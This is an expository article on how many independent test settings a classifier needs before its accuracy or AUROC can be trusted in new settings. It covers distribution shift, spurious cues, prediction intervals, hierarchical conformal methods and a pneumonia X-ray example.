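# How many test settings a classifier needs before its score transfers

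## Why a classifier's score changes from one setting to another

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A spam filter sorts emails, and a diagnostic model sorts patients. Developers test a classifier on cases whose right answers they already know and report the result as a score. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier gets right. Another common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

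A classifier can score well in five hospitals and badly in a sixth, so developers test it in several places before they trust it in a new one. The number of places they need depends on what they want to be sure of, whether they already used those places to build the classifier, and how the places differ.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures were taken in green pastures and most of the camel pictures in deserts. The classifier therefore labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, which works on nearly all the training pictures but fails on a cow on a beach.

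Suppose a company puts this classifier into a phone app that people use in many countries. Each country is then a setting, meaning a source of labelled cases with its own distribution of data. The usual term is environment or domain in machine learning and site in medicine. The deployment population is the set of countries where people will use the app, weighted by how often each one comes up. A score transfers when its value in the tested settings holds, within a stated margin, in new settings from that population.

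What counts as one setting is partly a matter of choice. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives formal book reviews and informal tweets as an example of two settings. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) says the settings of a medical classifier could be candidate hospitals, or possible changes to one hospital's setup. However settings are defined, researchers have to keep the data from each one separate. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image dataset, came from different writers under different conditions, and that its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes. Shuffling discards the information about what varies from writer to writer. A score on a random tenth of pooled data measures performance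 on the pool as a whole, even if the data came from fifty sources.

Some of the variation between measured scores is due to chance. If a classifier's true accuracy in a setting is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points on 100 random cases and 0.4 points on 10,000. Testing more cases from one hospital gives a more precise score for that hospital but doesn't show how the classifier will score at another, so the number of settings is a separate question from the number of cases.

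### What can differ between two settings

Settings can differ in the mix of inputs (covariate shift), the frequency of each label (prior probability shift), and the relation between the features and the label (concept shift). *Shift Happens* (2021) uses these names, following an older taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. The three shifts affect a score in quite different ways.

A classifier's score can change between settings because the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the animal app is right on 95% of daylight photos and 70% of dusk photos in every country. Its accuracy is 92.5% where 90% of photos are taken in daylight and the rest are taken at dusk, but 80% where only 40% are taken in daylight. An analyst who knows the two rates can predict the score in a new country by counting photos of each type, without any labels. This method fails when a country's photos include a type that no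 tested setting contained, because the app's accuracy on that type is unknown. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that, without prior knowledge, there is no justification for expecting a classifier to work outside the range of inputs it has encountered.

A change in label frequency can affect some scores greatly and others not at all. A test that catches 90% of sick patients and clears 80% of healthy ones has an accuracy of 85% when half the patients are sick and 81% when a tenth are. The share of its alarms that are correct falls further, from 82% to 33%. Its AUROC stays the same, because AUROC compares one positive case with one negative case, however many there are of each. A new mix of labels can also make a classifier look better. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports eight prediction tasks on business records in which accuracy on the test data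 ranged from 8.7 points lower to 63.4 points higher than on the validation data. It notes that accuracy can rise when the new data favour the majority classes.

The relation between features and label is the most troublesome of the three. Here the same photo, or the same blood value, points to a different answer in the new place. Green backgrounds may go with cows 90% of the time in one country and 10% of the time in another. No reweighting of known rates can repair the prediction, because the rates themselves have changed, and *Shift Happens* describes this kind of change as hard to adapt to in general. (The categories are less separate than the names suggest. When sick patients become rarer, the probability that a patient with a given blood value is sick falls too. What stays fixed under a pure change of label frequency is the distribution of blood values among the sick and among the healthy.)

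Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, put the inputs and the relation into one inequality:

error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + a × (change in inputs) + b × (change in relation)

The change in inputs is roughly the average distance the old inputs must move for their distribution to match the new one. This calculation pairs old inputs with nearby new ones, and the change in relation is the average difference between the labels of paired inputs. The factor a is large if the classifier's output can change a lot when its input changes slightly. The factor b depends only on how much the measure of error changes when the label changes.

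Chen and Xia tested this inequality on enzymes, treating each enzyme family as a setting. They trained a small neural network on 60 families to predict a transition temperature, then applied it to 120 others. (Predicting a temperature is regression, but the inequality also covers classifiers.) The calculated bound tracked the actual errors, and the change in relation drove the failures. Two facts slightly weaken that conclusion. The 60 training families were those with the smallest error in a preliminary fit, so the other 120 were harder from the start. Noise in the labels also inflates the estimate of the change in relation.

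A spurious cue is a feature whose relation to the label changes between settings, and a stable feature, which many papers call invariant, is one whose relation to the label stays the same in every setting. Not all papers use "spurious" this way. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) lists papers that apply it to any correlation that holds in the training data and fails later. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word because a feature caused by the label has a real connection to it, even if that connection varies between settings.

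Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways in which such a cue arises. First, the label may produce the cue. For example, doctors insert a chest tube after they diagnose a collapsed lung, so a tube in the X-ray predicts the diagnosis, but not at a clinic that takes its X-rays before treatment. Second, the label and the cue may share a cause, as when a region's poverty affects both the make of the scanner and the patients' health. Third, the way someone selected the data may create the cue, as when the photos chosen of cows mostly show them on grass. In all three cases the cue depends on local practice, which varies between settings.

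Tests in one setting can support a forecast for another only with some assumption about what changes between them. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible without an assumption about the nature of the shift. Most calculations of how many settings are needed assume that the tested and future settings are random draws from the same deployment population, a condition that is harder to meet than it looks.

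### What "the score transfers" can mean

The claim that a score transfers may mean any of three things, which we define using A, the classifier's true accuracy in a setting chosen at random from the deployment population.

- The average claim: the mean of A over new settings is as reported, give or take a margin.
- The most-settings claim: A is at least some threshold t in all but a small share δ of new settings, or P(A ≥ t) ≥ 1 − δ.
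- The every-setting claim: A is at least t in every possible setting.

The right claim about a classifier's score depends on who will use the classifier. A company that earns a little from each photo, across many settings, can rely on the average score. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model will use it in only one setting, and the model may do badly there even if its average score elsewhere is good.

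On real data, a classifier's average score can be far from its score in a single setting. Eastwood and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to recognise animal species in pictures from 243 camera traps and tested it on 48 other traps, treating each trap as a setting. Its average loss (a measure of error, where lower is better) was 1.31. Half the new traps had a loss of 0.76 or less, but a tenth had a loss of 2.73 or more, and the worst reached 5.25. They note that these test traps may be harder than randomly chosen ones, so the exact figures are not a reliable forecast for another trap.

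The ranking of two classifiers can also depend on whether the claim is about the average loss or the worst setting. On a collection of molecules with 43,793 test settings, Eastwood and colleagues compared ordinary training with their own method, which targets the settings with the highest loss. Ordinary training had a slightly lower average loss, 0.051 against 0.053, but its loss in the worst setting was more than twice as high, 16.04 against 7.16. The worst-setting comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the settings average fewer than four molecules each and a single odd molecule can produce the worst loss.

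The every-setting claim differs from the others because no finite set of tests can establish it without further assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues count even hypothetical settings as possible ones, such as a world with the Sun switched off. Eastwood and colleagues note that nobody can solve the worst-case problem from finitely many settings without restricting how settings may differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* assumes that the expected label, given its direct causes, stays the same while nearly everything else may change. Under a restriction like that, a proof can cover settings that nobody has seen. Rosenfeld and colleagues also aim for the worst case, and remark that ordinary training already handles the average. Theorems about stable features therefore mostly concern the every-setting claim, while test scores bear on the average and most-settings claims. Much confusion about "how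 many settings" comes from using a number from one literature to answer a question in the other.

### Testing, choosing and training

Testers may also use the same ten hospitals to test a finished classifier, which its developers stopped changing before anyone looked at these hospitals. The ten scores are then a representative sample of its scores at other hospitals, provided the ten hospitals are representative.

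Developers may instead use the ten hospitals to choose among classifiers, for example by trying thirty versions and keeping the one with the best average. That average is biased upward, partly through luck and partly because a version that exploits a cue shared by the ten hospitals will tend to win. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) warns of this second effect, in which selection on tests that do not reflect the intended deployment can reinforce reliance on spurious correlations.

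Finally, developers may train the classifier on all ten hospitals. Because it has then adapted to them, its scores there are the weakest evidence of how it would score at an eleventh. But if the strength of a cue differs visibly among the ten, a training method can in principle detect this and discard the cue, which testing cannot do. The number of training settings needed to tell stable features from the rest is therefore a separate question from the number of test settings needed.

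### A toy model of a spurious cue

A small model makes these differences concrete. There are two labels and two features. The stable feature is right 80% of the time in every setting. The cue agrees with the label with probability p, and p varies between settings. One classifier, the stable one, always follows the stable feature, so its accuracy is 80% everywhere. The other follows the cue in 60% of cases and the stable feature in the remaining 40%, with no connection between which feature it follows in a case and which one is right. Its accuracy is

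0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × p = 0.32 + 0.6p.

| How often the cue agrees with the label (p) | Cue-following classifier | Stable classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The two classifiers tie at p = 0.80. If p lies between 0.90 and 0.95 in every tested setting, the cue-following classifier scores between 86% and 89% in each and beats the stable one by six to nine points, however many settings are tested. A tester who takes this consistency as evidence of robustness will pick the wrong classifier, and will grow more confident in that choice with each added setting. The tester cannot tell from these scores that the cue-following classifier would score 38% in a setting where the cue has reversed.

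The 60% is only one choice. A classifier that follows the cue in a share s of cases has accuracy 0.8 + s(p − 0.8), which rises with s when p is above 0.8 and falls with s when p is below it. So if developers rank classifiers that differ only in s, the order in the tested settings is exactly the reverse of the order in a setting where the cue fails. Machine-learning researchers have more often seen the opposite pattern, called "accuracy on the line", in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that noisy data and nuisance features can be enough to turn the relation negative. In the toy model, label errors would lower the accuracy of the stable feature and make it easier for a cue to beat, which may be why noise matters.

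Experiments with trained classifiers give results much like those in the table. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits red or green and trained classifiers to predict a label that the digit's shape predicted correctly 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training setting, 90% in the other and 10% in the new one. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in the training settings and 17.1% accurate in the new setting. The same kind of network, given only grey digits, scored about 73% in both the training and new settings.

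Grunenwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text. They corrupted 20% of the labels, so that the genuine signal could be right at most about 80% of the time. They also inserted a marker word that matched the label in 70% of cases in one training setting, 90% in the other, and never in the new setting. On three datasets, ordinary classifiers scored about 81% on fresh data from the training settings, but in the new setting they scored 12% on book reviews, 15% on film plots and 42% on news articles. Pooled over the two training settings, the marker matched the label 80% of the time, so it was no more accurate than the genuine signal could be, but the classifiers still relied on it heavily.

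How heavily a classifier relies on the cue seems to depend on how hard the genuine task is. In a further experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues had classifiers predict a person's profession from a biography, with gender as the cue, and reversed the link between gender and profession in the new setting. Ordinary classifiers averaged 28% in the new setting when the two professions were close in meaning and 58% when they were far apart. Training therefore determines the share s, and developers rarely know its value.

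The experimenters built these reversals on purpose, and a cue that never agrees with the label is harsher than most shifts that occur naturally. The experiments show that real classifiers can fail this way, but they don't show how common the failure is, and standard benchmarks are a poor guide to that. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) audited leading datasets for testing on new distributions and concluded that most lack the kind of shift that would lower the score of a classifier that relies on a cue. In the toy model's terms, most of these benchmarks add settings, but none with a low p.

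Averages within a new dataset can also hide the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports subsets of standard test sets, sometimes more than half of the data, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. The method searches for such subsets, so finding some is expected, but their size and the related meanings of the examples in them are harder to attribute to the search.

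### When one deployment setting in ten reverses the cue

Suppose 90% of the settings in the deployment population are ordinary, with p spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.95, and the other 10% are reversed, with p = 0.10. The cue-following classifier averages 87.5% accuracy in the ordinary settings and 38% in the reversed ones, so its mean accuracy over the whole population is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.38, or about 82.6%.

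The cue-following classifier's average is still higher than the stable classifier's 80%, and anyone who cares only about the average should prefer it until reversed settings make up about 15% of the population. With a threshold of 75% accuracy and a tolerance of one setting in twenty, the most-settings claim holds for the stable classifier but not for the cue-following one. On the every-setting claim, the guaranteed accuracy is 38% for the cue-following classifier and 80% for the stable one. Statisticians summarise such variation by the between-setting spread, τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true score across settings. Here τ is about 15 points for the cue-following classifier and zero for the stable one.

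Testers, who do not know any of this in advance, draw k settings at random and look at the scores. Each draw misses the reversed settings with probability 0.9, so all k draws miss them with probability 0.9^k. That probability is 59% for 5 tests and 35% for 10, and it first drops below 5% at 29. A tester who has missed them sees accuracies between 86% and 89% and would estimate τ at around one point.

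Estimating the average score takes fewer tests than checking that the score holds in every setting. With five tests, the most likely outcomes are no reversed setting, which gives a mean of about 87.5%, and one reversed setting, which gives about 77.6%. Each mean is about five points from the true average, and together these outcomes cover 92% of cases. Five settings may therefore be enough for a rough average, but 29 are needed for a 95% chance of finding even one failure of a kind that affects a tenth of all settings. If the cue reverses in only one setting in a thousand, 29 tests will miss the reversal 97% of the time, and no practical number of tests could show that the score holds in every setting.

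The figure of 29 also assumes that settings are drawn at random. Testers who choose settings where labelled data are easy to get may sample only those where the cue holds, in which case they will miss every reversed setting, however large k is.

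## How many settings it takes to test a finished classifier

Suppose a tester wants to know how a finished classifier will score in new settings. The tester draws k settings independently from the deployment population, labels some cases in each, and calculates one score per setting. Fairly simple probability then gives the number of settings needed. The calculation no longer holds if the developers used the same settings to choose the classifier, if the settings resemble one another, or if they come from a different population. Later sections cover these problems.

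### When every tested setting passes

The 29 tests in the example of the reversed cue come from a general rule. The tester fixes a pass mark, such as 80% accuracy, and decides what share of failing settings is tolerable. Call that share γ, and let δ now stand for the tester's risk of being wrong. If more than a share γ of all settings would fail, the chance that k random settings all pass is below (1 − γ)^k. So a tester who sees k passes and no failures can claim, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a share γ of settings fail, as long as

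(1 − γ)^k ≤ δ.

At 95% confidence, this takes 14 settings for γ = 20%, 29 for 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%, or roughly 3/γ.

The 95% figure means that at most 5% of classifiers that fail in more than a tenth of settings would pass all 29 tests. If a company submits mostly bad classifiers, most of the few that pass may still be bad.

The data are still useful after one failure. With 28 passes and one failure, the 95% limit on the failing share rises from 10% to about 15%. To keep the limit at 10%, a tester should plan for 46 settings to allow one failure, or 61 to allow two. The tester can't drop the failed hospital and draw a replacement, because almost any classifier can produce a run with no failures that way.

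The stricter versions of the test also reject many good classifiers. A classifier that fails in only 1% of settings has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 tests.

A setting passes or fails on the classifier's measured score, which can differ from the true accuracy there. A classifier with a true accuracy of 78% at a hospital will score 80% or more on 100 random cases about 36% of the time. Strictly speaking, the rule limits the chance that a new setting would fail a test of the same size.

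Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, handle this with a safety margin. They study federated learning, in which many devices train one model without handing over their data, and they treat each device as a setting. For K settings with n cases each, their margin is

√( ln((K + 1)/δ) / 2n ).

With 29 settings, 1,000 cases in each and δ = 5%, the margin is 5.7 points, so a setting counts as above 80% only if its measured accuracy is above 85.7%. With 100 cases in each, the margin is 18 points, and few classifiers could score above the required 98%.

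Their theorem also covers every pass mark at once, so a tester can use the same data to limit the share of settings below 70%, 80% or 90%, but this takes many more settings. The theorem adds a margin of √(ln(2(K + 1)/δ)/2K) to the observed share of failures. This margin is 35 percentage points for 29 settings and falls to 10 points only at about 500. It is the same for every pass mark, so it has to be large enough for a pass mark that half the settings miss, where the share is hardest to estimate. The number of settings needed therefore grows roughly as 1/γ², compared with 1/γ when every tested setting meets a single pass mark.

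Najafi and colleagues checked their bounds on image datasets. They calculated the bounds from 500 simulated devices and tested them on 500 others, and the bounds held. But they made each device's data by applying random changes to a common dataset, so the devices were independent draws from one population. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether real hospitals or countries are also independent draws from one population.

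### Using the worst tested score as a forecast

A tester without a natural pass mark can use the lowest of the k scores instead. The k tested settings and the next one are all random draws from the same population, so each is equally likely to score lowest. Ignoring ties, the new setting therefore scores below all the tested ones with probability 1/(k + 1). With 19 tested settings, that is one in twenty, so a forecast that the next setting will do at least as well as the worst of the 19 will be right 95% of the time.

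The 5% from 19 settings is an average over all the sets of 19 that the tester might have drawn, so it is not equivalent to the 5% that the pass-fail rule gives with 59. In some draws the worst score is very low, and hardly any new setting scores below it. In others all 19 settings come from the better part of the population, and many new settings score below the worst of them.

The share of the population that scores below the worst of k settings is more than γ with probability (1 − γ)^k, the same expression as before. For 19 settings, this share has a median of 3.6%, but it is above 5% in 38% of draws and above 10% in 14% of draws. For 59 settings it is above 5% in only 5% of draws. (This also means that the tester may set the pass mark after looking at the data, provided it is no higher than the lowest score.)

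The number of test settings to use depends on how many times someone will rely on the result. A hospital that buys one classifier faces one new setting, and its 5% risk already includes the chance that the tester drew a lucky set of test settings. A regulator who approves a classifier for thousands of hospitals relies on one draw for all of them. If that draw was lucky, the classifier may fail in hundreds of hospitals, so the regulator has more reason to ask for 59 settings.

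### A prediction interval from a few settings

With five settings, the rank argument gives a one-in-six chance that the next score will be below the worst of the five. That chance is too high for a 95% forecast, so a forecast from so few settings needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The usual assumption is that true scores follow a normal curve with standard deviation τ, the between-setting spread.

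A new score differs from the average of the k tested scores for two reasons. The new setting has its own deviation from the population mean, with variance τ², and the tested average has an error of its own, with variance τ²/k. The total variance is τ²(1 + 1/k). The tester doesn't know τ, so the tester uses the standard deviation s of the k scores and widens the interval to allow for the error in s. This gives the 95% prediction interval

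mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier of s, t × √(1 + 1/k), is 3.04 for 5 settings, 2.37 for 10 and 2.14 for 20, and it approaches 1.96 as k grows.

Suppose a diagnostic model has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.78 in five hospitals, each measured on many patients. The mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.067. The 95% confidence interval for the average, mean ± t × s/√k, runs from about 0.81 to 0.97. The 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital runs from 0.69 to 1.09. The upper end is impossible because the interval is calculated on the raw AUROC scale, which ignores the maximum of 1. The lower end is more worrying, because a reader who sees only "0.89 (0.81 to 0.97)" could easily take 0.81 as the worst to expect in a sixth hospital.

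*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) made this distinction between the mean and the whole distribution for meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies, and proposed a simple prediction interval. With many settings, the prediction interval can be far wider than the confidence interval for the mean. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) analysed QRISK2, a British model of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, in 364 general practices. Its average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. Testing more practices would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval can't become much narrower because the practices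 really do differ.

This table sets the normal model beside the two methods that assume no shape.

| Settings tested | Largest failing share if all pass (95% confidence) | Chance that a new setting scores below the worst | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 17% | 3.04 s |
| 10 | 26% | 9% | 2.37 s |
| 20 | 14% | 5% | 2.14 s |
| 59 | 5% | 2% | 2.02 s |

Five passes in five tests are compatible with failure in 45% of settings, yet the normal model gives a 95% interval from the same five scores. The difference comes entirely from assuming that scores follow a normal curve. In the reversed-cue example, a tenth of settings reverse the cue and score 38%, and five random tests will more often than not miss all of them. The tester then calculates a prediction interval of roughly 85% to 90%, which excludes the 38% scores because the curve was fitted only to the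 higher cluster.

Even when the normal assumption is right, the interval's 95% coverage is again an average over draws. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses in each of 3,024 scenarios and calculated how much of the true distribution each interval covered. One method, a parametric bootstrap, kept the average coverage near 95% even with three to five studies. But in one scenario with five studies, 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the distribution, a few covered only 20% to 60%, and very few covered about 95%. The coverages clustered around 95% only with about 100 studies.

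Statisticians call the stricter version a tolerance limit. It is the normal model's counterpart to the rank-based requirement of 59 settings. With five settings, the one-sided 95% forecast limit for the next setting is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. The tolerance limit, which at least 95% of settings exceed with 95% confidence, is 4.2 standard deviations below the mean. For the five hospitals, these limits are AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.61.

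When each setting has few cases, the tester must also separate real differences between settings from chance. If τ is 0.06 and the average accuracy is 85%, scores measured on 40 cases per setting have a standard deviation of about 0.082. The interval that Higgins and colleagues proposed uses an estimate of τ itself:

mean ± t × √(estimated τ² + squared standard error of the mean),

now with k − 2 degrees of freedom. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of t with k − 2 an ad hoc modification, and Mátrai and colleagues also find no convincing theory behind it. In their simulations, subtracting the chance variation often left an estimated τ of zero. The interval then shrank until it covered little more than the average. In a scenario with small real differences and 30 studies, a noticeable group of intervals covered only about 40% of the distribution.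 An estimate of zero between-setting spread from small samples is therefore poor evidence that a classifier's score is stable.

A prediction interval can also describe a whole curve. In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025) calculate one for a calibration curve, which compares the risks that a model predicts with how often the disease occurs. The result is a band in which to expect a new hospital's curve. They illustrate the method with a model for ovarian tumours and 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, which they reduced to 14 settings by merging some small hospitals.

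### Why scores near 1 need another scale

The upper limit of 1.09 is impossible because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The interval is symmetric, but an AUROC of 0.89 can fall much further than it can rise, so the lower limit is also too high.

Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, used simulation to examine how AUROCs are distributed across studies. They generated 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, large enough that almost none of the variation between studies was due to chance. When the predictor's effect varied between studies, the AUROCs were skewed, most of all when their average was around 0.9. The logit transformation, ln(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)), removed more of the skew than a logarithm or an arcsine, but some remained when the predictor's effect was strong or varied a lot.

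To use it, the tester transforms each score, calculates the interval, and transforms the limits back. For the five hospitals, the transformed scores have a mean of 2.22 and a standard deviation of 0.64. The prediction interval becomes 0.57 to 0.98, instead of 0.69 to 1.09. The change of scale brings the upper limit below 1, and it also moves the lower limit from the score of a mediocre classifier to a score only slightly better than guessing. The confidence interval for the average hardly changes, at 0.81 to 0.95.

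The original and logit scales give more similar prediction intervals when there are more settings. For QRISK2 in 25 general practices, Snell and colleagues obtained intervals of 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale.

### Dividing the labels between settings and cases

Labels cost money, so a tester with a fixed number of them has to choose between many cases in a few settings and a few cases in many. If k settings have n cases each, the variance of the average score is

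τ²/k + σ²/(kn),

where σ² is the variance of the result on a single case. For an accuracy of 0.85, σ² is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. The second term depends only on the total number of labels, kn. The first depends only on the number of settings, and no amount of labelling within a setting reduces it.

Suppose the tester has 2,000 labels and τ is 0.06.

| Settings | Cases in each | Standard error of the average accuracy |
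|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.012 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

A tester who pools the 2,000 cases and ignores the settings will calculate a standard error of 0.008 in every row. With five settings of 400 cases, the correct standard error is 3.5 times as large.

The formula also gives the number of settings needed for the average claim. If s is 0.06 and each setting has plenty of cases, the tester needs 9 settings for a 95% margin of 5 points and 18 for a margin of 3 points. Both are far fewer than the 59 needed to limit the failing share to 5%, but the number needed for the average claim rises in proportion to τ², the square of the spread between settings.

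Najafi and colleagues also bound the average loss, and their bound contains a term that shrinks only when the number of cases per setting grows. This term looks like a by-product of the proof, so it is probably not a reason to avoid testing on fifty settings of 40 cases each. The variance formula has no such term, because chance errors in different settings partly cancel when the tester averages them.

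One case per setting is best for the average accuracy if settings are free, but they rarely are. A new hospital means contracts, ethics approval and someone to extract the data. Let a new setting cost c_s and a label cost c_l. The best number of cases per setting is then

n = (σ/τ) × √(c_s/c_l).

In the example, σ/τ is about 6. If adding a hospital costs as much as 100 labels, the tester should label about 60 cases in each. If it costs as much as 1,000 labels, the tester should label about 190 cases in each. The formula doesn't include the budget, so a tester with more money should add hospitals rather than label more cases in each. A rough estimate of the costs is enough, because in the 100-label case, labelling half or twice the best number of cases raises the variance by only about 12%.

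Other aims need more cases per setting. An AUROC requires both positive and negative cases in each setting, which may take hundreds of patients if the disease is rare. Estimating τ from a fixed number of labels works best with roughly σ²/τ² cases per setting, or 35 here, if a new setting adds no expense beyond its labels. A pass-fail test needs even more, because the standard error of a single hospital's accuracy is almost 6 percentage points with 40 cases.

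### Distribution-free methods for grouped cases

Some users need a guarantee about individual predictions more than they need a score. Conformal prediction gives one by replacing a single answer with a set, such as "cow or camel", that contains the right answer with a chosen probability 1 − α. It doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, but it does assume that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when cases come in groups, because, for example, two patients from the same hospital tend to be more alike than two patients from different hospitals.

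*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) restores exchangeability by drawing one case at random from each group. The k chosen cases and one case from a new group are then random draws from the same mixture, so the rank argument applies to them. For a two-sided interval, this method needs at least 2/α − 1 groups, or 39 for 95% coverage. With fewer groups, it can return a set containing every possible answer, which is valid but useless. The method also discards most of the data, so two runs can give quite different intervals.

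Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the cases. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the model on some of the groups and set aside K others for calibration.
2. Give every calibration case a number that measures how badly the right answer fits the model's output.
3. Give each calibration group a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its cases, and place the remaining 1/(K + 1) at infinity to stand for the new group.
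4. Find the 1 − α quantile of these weighted numbers, and include in the prediction set every answer whose number is no higher.

If 1/(K + 1) is larger than α, the quantile is infinite and the set includes every answer. Useful sets at 95% coverage therefore need at least 19 calibration groups, the same number as in the rank argument and for the same reason. If each group has one case, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. A tester who treats each setting's score as that one case gets the same forecast as from ranks.

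The true coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2/(K + 1) when there are no ties, so the sets can be wider than necessary when K is small. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the weight at infinity, which forces the method to use a more extreme quantile of the observed numbers, (1 − α)(K + 1)/K. For 90% coverage this is the 99th percentile with 10 groups and the 91st with 100.

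Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with a target coverage of 80%, using half the groups for training and half for calibration. Their method covered 85.5% of new cases with 20 groups and 81.3% with 100. A method from Dunn and colleagues, which averages the groups' distributions and puts no weight at infinity, covered 76.6% with 20 groups and 79.5% with 100. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of many groups, and ten calibration groups were too few for it to reach the target.

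These guarantees again average coverage over settings, so a method with 90% coverage could be right for every patient in nine hospitals and wrong for every patient in the tenth. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask for a guarantee closer to the most-settings claim. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sets must cover at least a share 1 − α of the cases in a new setting. One of their methods finds the threshold that each calibration setting would have needed, ranks these thresholds, and takes a high one. The probability 1 − δ is still an average over the tested settings, so a δ of 5% takes 19 calibration settings rather than 59.

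They tried this on measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, with each electrode as a setting. Five electrodes supplied the training and calibration data, with roughly 20,000 measurements each. For any δ below 0.33, the method returned the whole range from 0 to 2,000, whatever α was. This is because splitting five electrodes in half can leave only two for calibration. By the rank argument, the lowest possible δ with two electrodes is one in three, however many measurements each one supplies.

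Both Duchi and colleagues and Mallick and colleagues get smaller sets by using a few labelled cases from the new setting. But the new group is then incomplete in a way the old groups are not, which breaks the symmetry behind the guarantee. To restore it, Mallick and colleagues pick one of the larger old groups at random, pretend that the new group will grow to the same size, and remove the old group from the calibration data. They use half of the new cases to adjust the model's predictions to the new group and the other half for calibration, and the guarantee of 1 − α still holds.

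A few local labels also help a lot with ordinary scores. In the example with τ = 0.06, a tester who knew the exact accuracy at every other hospital would still forecast the next hospital's accuracy with a standard deviation of 6 points. Accuracy measured on 35 patients from that hospital also has a standard error of 6 points. A hospital that only wants to know its own score therefore learns as much from labelling 35 of its own cases as from testing the classifier everywhere else.

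## What testing across hospitals shows about clinical models

The number of settings a tester needs depends on how much the score varies between them, which can only be learned from data. Medical researchers have the longest record of testing finished models at hospitals that weren't involved in building them, and they have sometimes found out why the scores changed.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

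In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

A network can predict pneumonia partly by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from, because pneumonia appeared on 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. Zech and colleagues measured how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images showed. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.861, because over 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH.

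They then trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

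Finally, they varied the strength of the cue. Each version used 10,000 patients from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A stronger cue raised the score in the familiar settings and lowered it in the new one, as in the toy model.

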